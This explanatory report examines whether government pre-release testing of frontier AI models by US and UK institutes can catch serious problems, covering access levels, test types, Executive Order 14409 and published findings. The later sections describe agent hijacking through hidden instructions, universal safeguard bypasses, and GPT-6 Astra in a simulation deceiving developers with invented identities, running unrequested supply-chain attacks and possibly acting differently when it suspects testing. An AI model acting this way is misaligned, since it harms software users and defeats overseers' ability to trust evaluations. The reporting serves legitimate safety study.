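# Whether government inspection of AI models can catch major problems before they cause serious damage

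## What is government inspection of an AI model, and what counts as catching a problem?

In a government inspection of an AI model, a public body, or assessors acting for it, uses tests, documents or direct access to find out what the model can do, how well its maker has guarded it against abuse, and whether it could cause serious harm. The practice is new. Britain assembled a testing team in 2023, the US government made its first agreements with developers in 2024, and on 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to design a scheme for companies to show their most capable models to the government before release. Companies take part voluntarily in both countries, though Britain's AI minister has declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

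Audits that a company commissions for itself are not government inspection. In September 2026, several large developers signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a common auditor chosen by the government.

Inspectors mostly look at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A model can lose this status without changing, because better ones appear. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building models of this class. The article uses three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report of 2026: people may misuse a model, for instance to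 attack computer networks or make a chemical weapon; the model may malfunction, up to the point where its operators lose control of it; and wide adoption may harm society as a whole, for example through mass unemployment. Testing a single model before release can give a government some information about misuse and malfunction, but very little about unemployment.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a neural network by having computers adjust its parameters, the billions of numerical values inside it, until it predicts text and code well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. The company ends up with several versions of the model: intermediate snapshots, often a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses anything, and the version for customers. The safeguards on the customer version are the trained refusals,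 filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and controls on user accounts.

A company's own staff usually get the model first and use it to write code and run experiments. Selected customers may come next. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced in June that about 200 would have it, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The company then releases the model to the public through an app or a paid interface for programmers. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters, which anyone can download and keep. After release, developers keep changing the product by updating the model or connecting it to new tools.

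A government can inspect a model at any of these points. Under Trump's order, a developer can ask for an assessment while a model is still under development. The US testing centre, CAISI, has examined models both before and after release. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. CAISI has had to wait until Chinese open-weight models were released to assess them, as it did with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

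Inspecting an early version of the model leaves more time for tests and repairs, but that version may differ from the one customers eventually get. The finished version is the right one to test, but it is only available close to the launch date.

### How an inspection works

Without a law that compels access, an inspection begins with an agreement. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government their major new models before and after public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that, according to a spokesperson in 2026, both partnerships continue under updated terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. The announcement from the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports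 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Microsoft also has an agreement with the British institute. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents both agreements as long-term research partnerships, since one-off tests would not be enough to improve the methods.

Next the developer gives testers a model or, more often, a connection to one. If a tester asks the version customers use for help with a cyberattack and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards held that time, but not whether the model could have helped. For this reason, NIST says, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

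Inspection also gives more precise results when the tester can see further inside the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. A tester who can see these probabilities depends less on which answers the model happens to produce. With white-box access, the tester can study the full internal activity and retrain the model to see how it then behaves.

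Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal, and Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out a model's size from its word probabilities. They propose protections used in other industries: connections that never expose the parameters, logs of everything a tester does, confidentiality agreements, and supervised reading rooms. They also want testers to have more time and more information, such as the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. The British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers get more than 20 working days at the long end of the range that Charnock and colleagues describe.

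The tests that follow are of four main kinds. The cheapest is a set of questions with known answers, on laboratory methods or software flaws for instance, which a computer can mark. Models do not always answer the same way, so testers repeat the questions. The British AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running only where the results are not yet precise enough. Question sets measure a model's knowledge better than its ability to finish a long task.

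Testers go further with simulated tasks, in which they set the model up as an agent that acts through software tools over many steps. They give it a goal, such as breaking into a replica of a company network, and score how far it gets. An agent can get a good score in a way the testers didn't intend. "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a post on the research blog of CAISI's successor, discusses this problem. Careful testers therefore read the record of the run as well as the score.

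In the third kind, experts try to make the model misbehave. They look for a bypass, which is a way around the safeguards, by rephrasing forbidden requests, splitting them into harmless-looking parts or inventing a pretext. The fourth kind is a trial in which volunteers attempt a task, some with the model and some with only ordinary sources. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helps. Of the four kinds, this one comes closest to answering the question a government cares about most, but it is slow because the organisers must recruit volunteers and wait for them to finish.

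The result of every kind of test depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. A weak result may mean that the model is weak, or that testers gave it poor instructions or left out tools it needed.

An inspection ends with the evaluators' report and the developer's response. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. In response to the findings, the developer may retrain the model, strengthen the filters, restrict which customers can use it or postpone the launch. The public may learn nothing of this. The 2024 agreements did not provide for openness about test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

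### Who inspects

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute, under a 2023 executive order, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently because Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department and is the industry's main contact in government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads the unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and writes guidance for developers, recently on how to prepare for incidents during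 training and testing.

The centre's position is unsettled. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. By November, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The security agencies are responsible for classified work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, leads the evaluation of a model's cyber capabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, also has input.

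Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has run evaluations since November 2023 and has often worked with the Americans. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, and in 2026 they assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. UK AISI's research agenda covers loss of control as well as misuse.

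The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the European Union. Developers can sign a Code of Practice, promising outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, "appropriate" could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching these three phrases to the three depths of access. Under their proposal, black-box tests might be enough for a minor update, while a model far more capable than its predecessors would need white-box access.

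### The process under Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2026 created a second American track beside CAISI's agreements. It is narrower in subject, because it concerns cyber capabilities, and it puts the security agencies in front. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

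1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks, meaning standard tests whose content is secret, for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
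4. Developer and government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come before the public launch. That is about 21 working days, so a developer who grants the whole period gives inspectors roughly what Charnock and colleagues count as a long evaluation. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also bars reading this section as authority for a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance.

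The agencies finished the detailed framework by the deadline at the start of August, and the White House has kept it private. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Outsiders know little about it, mainly from leaks. People who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August said that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry also don't know who the trusted partners are. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the framework has no procedure for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before release. The text was still unpublished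 in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the range of models it covers among the unknowns.

Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute hostile to the administration, points out that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after the order, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and it could not launch the model broadly until officials agreed in July. These events show that a company may have strong reasons to submit a model even when no law requires it.

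### What counts as a catch

In this report, a major problem is a property of a model that could lead to deaths, large economic loss or loss of control over important systems. Catching such a problem requires six things, not just finding it.

1. The developer submits the model. Under a voluntary scheme it can decline, and open models fall outside the American framework altogether.
2. Access comes early enough for tests and repairs. Thirty days before release to partners may be early for the public and late for the company's own staff, who may have used the model for some time.
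3. The tests look for the problem. A cyber benchmark will not reveal that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen.
4. The problem shows in the tests. It may stay hidden because the testers had the wrong version, too little time or poor elicitation.
5. The inspectors judge the result rightly. They can dismiss a real danger, which is a miss, or raise a false alarm over one that is not there. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access and more time to reduce both errors.
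6. Someone acts before serious damage occurs. A correct report that nobody heeds prevents nothing.

Soon after Trump signed the order, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, named three possible gaps in it: major developers might stay out, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short. These gaps concern the early conditions, so any one of them could make a scheme fail, however good its tests were.

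Because all six must hold, the chance of a catch is a product. Let p₁ be the probability that the developer submits the model, p₂ the probability that access then comes early enough, and so on, each on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Then

P(catch) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

If each of the six probabilities were 90%, the result would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If only half of all dangerous models ever reach the inspectors, even perfect tests cannot raise the chance of a catch above 50%. A second inspection after release can improve the odds if it happens before any serious damage and the second team does not repeat the first team's mistakes.

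Under this definition, inspectors can catch a problem after a model's release, as long as they find the flaw and the developer fixes it before anyone is seriously harmed. This is much harder with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

It also matters whether the problem lies in the model, its safeguards or the way people use it. Mythos, for example, can find and exploit serious software flaws, and filters don't remove that ability from the model. The same ability helps defenders, so a dangerous capability is not always a reason to withhold a model. Safeguards fail when a user gets an answer to a forbidden request by rewording it. Even when the model and its safeguards work as intended, people can create danger by how they use them, as when a firm gives an agent the passwords to its payment system and lets it run unsupervised.

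Dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and dangers in use each call for a different test and a different repair. To measure what the model can do, testers need a version without safeguards, and if the results are alarming, the developer may have to retrain the model or restrict who gets it. To judge the safeguards, testers need the product as customers will receive it, filters included, and the developer can often fix a bypass without changing the underlying model. To find a danger in use, testers must know which tools and permissions the agent will have, and the repair may be as simple as taking away a password. Some of those tools and permissions will not be settled when inspectors have the model, because customers will choose them after release.

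## Why might early access let a government prevent harm?

The argument for early access rests on four claims: some harms can't be undone once a model is released, companies have too little reason to prevent them, governments know things about weapons and attacks that companies don't, and an outside tester has less reason than the developer to overlook bad results. All four are plausible, but they hold better for some models and dangers than for others.

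### The case for looking before release

Releasing a model is hardest to undo when people can copy it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA, a language model. In February 2023, Meta offered its parameters only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, while running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could build one. Release is easier to reverse when the model stays on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. Even then, switching it off does not bring back stolen data or end an outbreak, and rivals commonly matched newly announced results within one or two years.

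Companies may have too little incentive to test a model before launch, because their owners don't bear all of the damage it could do. Suppose a launch has a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the company is worth $200 billion and cannot pay out more than that, its owners face an expected loss of at most $200 million. If further tests would remove the danger but cost the company $500 million in lost sales, the owners do better by launching now, although society as a whole does worse. Economists call the part of the cost that falls on other people an externality.

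Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, complains that the companies racing to ship products also decide whether those products are safe. Companies sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos, but Hatheway argues that relying on this restraint makes the public's safety depend on who happens to be running the company.

Classified knowledge is the government contribution that a company would find hardest to replace. A developer can check whether its model helps with published methods of attack, but not with methods that only an intelligence agency knows. It may also not recognise when an unremarkable answer supplies the step at which real weapons programmes stalled. But expertise in weapons does not give government testers expertise in AI, and Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private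 owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Government testers may therefore need the developer's help to get the best out of a model. The Congressional Research Service also notes that attackers may target the federal systems that hold both model details and secret threat data.

A tester who earns nothing from the launch has less to lose by reporting bad news than an employee does. This is a reason to add outside tests to the company's own. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that internal testing has no substitute, because the developer's staff know the design and can have deeper access to the model. Government testers are not necessarily independent. Hatheway doubts that CAISI is, since it depends on voluntary agreements. An office that needs a company's consent to see its next model has some reason to be lenient about the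 current one.

### Repair, delay and defence

If all four claims hold, inspectors may learn of a problem that nobody would otherwise have told them about, and learn of it early enough to act. That knowledge can prevent harm if the developer repairs the model or delays or limits its release, or if defenders use the time to protect their systems.

Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to find out why a dangerous capability arose and then change the training data, the training tasks or the model's design. A developer who isn't confident of a safe result can train a smaller model instead. They warn against changes that improve only the test score. If a company trains its model on the inspectors' own questions, the model passes but the test no longer measures anything, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Training a frontier model can take several months, so a company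 that learns of a dangerous capability 30 days before release will probably add filters and refusals without removing the capability itself.

A delay or a limited release needs no technical fix. Anderljung and colleagues sort models into four classes:

- If a severe risk is very unlikely, even after later improvements to the model, no special limits apply.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain quite uncertain, the developer watches the model closely, for perhaps 12 months.
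- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer checks customers' identities, restricts retraining and monitors use.
- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

Early access could also help defenders without any change to the model itself. They could run the new model on their own software, then find and fix the flaws before attackers get the same tool. Security researchers usually give software makers a similar head start by reporting a flaw privately and keeping quiet until a fix is ready. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, drew this comparison in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), but he doubted that it goes very far. An ordinary report names a flaw that someone can fix, while a model is only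 a means of finding flaws, and Thickstun asked what the government meant to do with a model it received 30 days early.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure among the defensive purposes of Executive Order 14409, and trusted partners get early access for the same reason. The order's text, in the Federal Register, also partly answers Thickstun. Agencies must form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the findings and distribute patches. They must also help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, which could lead to repairs, but this process does not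 require anyone to repair or delay anything.

Early access helps most when defenders can act on it quickly. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that, under a draft of the order, the Pentagon would have used the time to secure its own systems and warn other organisations. The signed order allows a month, which may be enough to patch a well-run network but is hardly enough for every small hospital. It is far too short to protect a population against a new pathogen. For biological weapons, nearly all the benefit of early access would have to come from fixing the model or restricting its release, and the order's framework covers only cyber capabilities.

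### How the proposal developed

Shevlane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, made the case for testing in May 2023. They wanted to test both what a model can do and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. The results would guide decisions on training, release, security and what to tell outsiders. They suggested that regulators could set a minimum testing period before release, and that governments could require outside audits of highly capable models.

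They also called such testing "necessary but not sufficient". Nobody can list every route to a disaster in advance, and a model may have abilities that its makers have not noticed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when they got it to reason step by step.

Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulation that would set safety standards, let regulators see what developers are doing, and enforce the rules, possibly through licences like those in aviation, banking and medicine. Licensing seemed excessive to them for the models of 2023, whose capabilities did not appear dangerous enough to justify it. They worried that regulation could slow useful work, concentrate power in a few companies, fall under the industry's influence or give governments a power they might abuse. They also could not agree on how to define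 the models a law should cover. The 2026 order adopts a narrow, voluntary version of their proposal to let regulators see what developers are doing.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether the American system for approving drugs could serve as a model for regulating AI. They defined approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They doubted that copying the drug system directly would suit AI, because the boundaries of an AI system are harder to draw than those of a drug, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties besides the developer shape what the system does. They left the idea open, since better tests and experience with other AI rules might remove some of these obstacles.

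*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most concrete version of an approval scheme. At a "release gate", a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a high-risk model. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, safeguards or training. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to the advanced chips they need. This would address two weaknesses of a voluntary scheme: companies can stay out, and nobody has to act on the findings. It would also give the regulator far more power than American agencies have under the order.

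### What experts expect from audits before release

Experts favour outside audits, at least in principle. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to judge 27 safety measures and received 76 complete replies. Respondents rated each measure against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats to public safety such as chemical and biological weapons. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it. Almost two-thirds included such audits among the ten measures they would combine. Anderljung and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 51 experts, in which 98% agreed that leading laboratories should commission outside audits of their models and attempts to make them misbehave.

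These figures reflect opinions about a measure that hardly anyone had seen in use. Only six respondents to the 2024 survey (7.9%) came from industry, although industry made up 17.2% of those invited. Academics and non-profit staff, who may worry more about AI, were more likely to reply. The survey also left out costs, so a respondent could think audits were effective and still oppose them.

The wording of the question is a bigger limitation, because respondents had to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. They were therefore assuming most of the six conditions for catching a problem, including that the company submits the model, the testers do their job and someone competent acts on the result. The survey supports the claim that a good audit would help, but provides little evidence about whether a government would produce one.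 The "third party" could be a government or a private auditor, and several respondents doubted that governments have enough AI expertise for the role.

### A worked example

Invented figures for the six conditions illustrate how many dangerous models an inspection scheme can fail to catch, even if it is sound in principle. The example starts with 100 dangerous models that their developers would otherwise have released. As before, the figure for each condition is the chance that it holds if the earlier ones do.

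| Condition | Assumed chance | Models left of 100 | Chance of a catch if this condition were certain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The developer submits the model | 90% | 90 | 28% |
| Access comes early enough | 90% | 81 | 28% |
| The tests look for the problem | 70% | 57 | 36% |
| The problem shows in the tests | 70% | 40 | 36% |
| Inspectors judge the result rightly | 80% | 32 | 32% |
| Someone acts before serious damage | 80% | 25 | 32% |

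No single step looks hopeless, yet inspection stops only about 25 of the 100 models:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.25.

Making one condition certain divides this result by that condition's probability, so the least likely conditions offer the largest gain. Full participation by developers would raise the chance of catching a problem only to 28%, while tests that always looked for the right danger would raise it to 36%. Raising both of the 70% conditions to 90% would give 42%. The order would change with other figures. For example, if only half the developers submitted their models, participation would be the first thing to fix.

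Under a voluntary scheme, improving one step can make another worse. Suppose a longer access period raises the chance that the problem shows up from 70% to 80%, and the chance of a correct judgement from 80% to 85%. The total rises to 31%. But if the longer wait also deters companies, so that they submit only 70% of the dangerous models, the total falls to 24%, slightly below where it started. The draft order raised a similar trade-off. According to ITPro, some companies wanted 14 days instead of the draft's 90.

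### Delay, market power and false confidence

Critics of early access object first that it delays useful models. Defenders can also use a model that finds software flaws, and known methods of attack keep working while they wait for it. Some of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues expected audits to be burdensome and to slow innovation. Supporters of inspection can reply that it concerns very few models and that much of it can run alongside the company's own tests. In 2024, Belfield expected each of a handful of companies to carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year. At that pace, 30-day inspections would delay a company's releases by a total of one or two months a year at most. If a company released a new frontier model every two months, an inspection could take up half the time between releases.

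Anderljung and colleagues add that a disaster would slow innovation through public backlash and hurried rules. That is reasonable, though hard to measure. Hatheway argues that independent tests would speed up adoption by building trust, and cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey does not show that tests would reassure them.

Inspection may also favour large firms. A company with hundreds of lawyers and security staff can host inspectors more easily than a start-up, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead. Belfield answers that a start-up cannot afford to train a frontier model. If training costs billions, an inspection adds little to the total, and a threshold based on computing power exempts smaller developers. This reply depends on training staying expensive, and Belfield acknowledges that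 his proposals would be much less effective if better algorithms made training cheap. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for developers near the threshold.

None of this addresses the advantage that the American order gives some customers over others. A bank on the list of trusted partners can use a powerful new model to repair its systems while a rival that isn't on the list has to wait. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would make this advantage easier to defend, and so would including smaller institutions. The order mentions community banks and rural hospitals, so it at least allows for including them.

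False confidence is the more serious worry, because it could leave the public worse off than with no inspection. Shevlane and colleagues fear that people will put too much faith in test results and release risky models. Suppose that developers' own checks stop 40 of every 100 dangerous models, and government inspectors catch a quarter of the remaining 60, which is 15. Together they stop 55. If the developers relax because the government is checking too, and stop only 20, the inspectors catch a quarter of the remaining 80, which is another 20. The total is then 40, the same as with no inspection.

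Inspectors can limit what a favourable report implies by stating which dangers they tested for, with what access and for how long. Developers can still be required to do their own testing, whatever the government finds. The second of Anderljung and colleagues' four classes is for models in which testers have found no severe risk but remain uncertain. This distinguishes finding no severe risk from showing that a model is safe. They also recommend repeating a lighter version of the assessment about every three months after release, since users may by then have found ways to get more out of the model than the inspectors did.

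## What have government testers found before release?

The public knows of only a handful of cases in which a government tested an AI model before release. For several of them, the fullest account comes from the company that made the model.

In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test advanced models together and share access to them. The AI Security Institute published results from joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Its summaries describe both as evaluations before deployment and mention no repairs or delays afterward. Accounts of specific flaws and repairs came in 2025.

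### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The fastest repair on record followed a test of a product that had already been released. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access and used it to learn how the system worked, but began attacking the system only after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

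The two flaws looked harmless at first because other protections stood in an attacker's way. CAISI's testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. The combined attack worked about half the time. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers had mistakenly judged the flaws harmless, while OpenAI says CAISI had. If the inspection had ended a little sooner, both flaws would have been recorded as harmless.

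CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The public learned of them on 12 September. OpenAI does not say when the flaws were discovered, so outsiders cannot tell how long users were exposed. This counts as a catch because OpenAI fixed the flaws before any known damage, but early access only helped the testers prepare.

### Weak safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

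UK AISI's work with OpenAI began earlier in a product's life. In May 2025 it started attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal bypasses, methods that work on many different forbidden requests.

OpenAI gave the government testers its internal rules on biological misuse, helpful-only models and prototypes of the safeguards. It let them read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it turned off individual protections for them, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again.

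UK AISI's testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on the problems they found. OpenAI changed the product in response to some, corrected how it enforced its rules in response to others, and retrained its filters. One group of flaws had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering any check. At least some repairs came before a release. VentureBeat reports that outside testers of ChatGPT Agent, including UK AISI, found seven universal exploits, and that OpenAI put fixes in place before launch.

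American and British testers examined Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They tested several early versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes three kinds of weakness in general terms. Some inputs misled the filters about what they were checking, some requests were too well disguised for the filters to recognise, and software could automatically improve a weak attack until it worked. After one universal bypass, Anthropic redesigned the whole safeguard system because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

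Anthropic also gave the testers models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They could also see the scores the filters assigned, and so tell whether a new attempt was getting closer. An ordinary attacker has none of this help, so some of the weaknesses the testers found would have been much harder for a criminal to discover, although a criminal can keep trying for months.

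Both companies published their accounts on the same day, and both had reasons to present the cooperation as a success. Neither names a release it postponed. Anthropic says testers found weaknesses before and after deployment, but does not say which ones they found before deployment or how long the repairs took. The findings are still credible, because a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product.

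The repairs have made attacks harder but have not stopped them. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed several hours to find a universal bypass, up from minutes for an earlier generation of models, according to the British technology ministry's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they had examined. Two months later, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses against the best-defended systems.

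### Mythos Preview and the simulated network

The most striking British results in 2026 concerned what models can do without restrictions. UK AISI measures cyber capability with 95 short tasks and with "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and later in 6 of 10, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which could not check the figures against the institute's own page. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did better on the hardest short tasks, with an average pass rate of 71.4% compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among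 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the rise from three successes to six reflects rapid progress. If the true success rate had been 45% on both occasions, the model would score three or fewer about 27% of the time and six or more about 26% of the time. The institute's research shows that scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow, and that raising this limit changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. The results do show that by April, a model could sometimes carry out the whole attack without human help.

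### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its task

OpenAI could tell from its own tests, without a government's help, that GPT-6 Astra was good at attacking computers. The model broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

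UK AISI instead tested whether Astra would stay within its task. Before the release, its testers gave the model difficult security challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. Recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects prompted the test. In the institute's own earlier tests, agents had also acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

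In the simulation, Astra sometimes turned to a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. It invented identities to deceive developers, made useful contributions to gain their trust, and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Nobody had asked it to attack these targets. It completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks.

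OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives a lower figure for the same evaluation, 60 of 499 runs (12%). Stricter counting in the later publication cannot explain the difference, because the higher figure is for completed attacks. The two figures may come from different sets of runs. The card also reports that the behaviour fell to 2 of 500 runs when testers ruled out internet access more explicitly.

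Astra often asked for permission before it acted. In 27% of cases it went ahead after getting only automated messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that they were automated. It also frequently considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that it is in a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model. In some earlier real incidents, other companies' models went beyond what they were allowed to do after wrongly concluding that their environment was simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is not much of a safeguard against real harm.

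This finding conflicts with OpenAI's own. The company describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of its tests, it gave both models extremely hard security problems and left a tempting shortcut through equipment they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that equipment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In the British simulation, Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct because the temptations were different, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave more in the British one.

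### A harder network, tested again

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which gives results from a tougher range named Zero Energy. The range represents the network of a company that does sensitive research. It had no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

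Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

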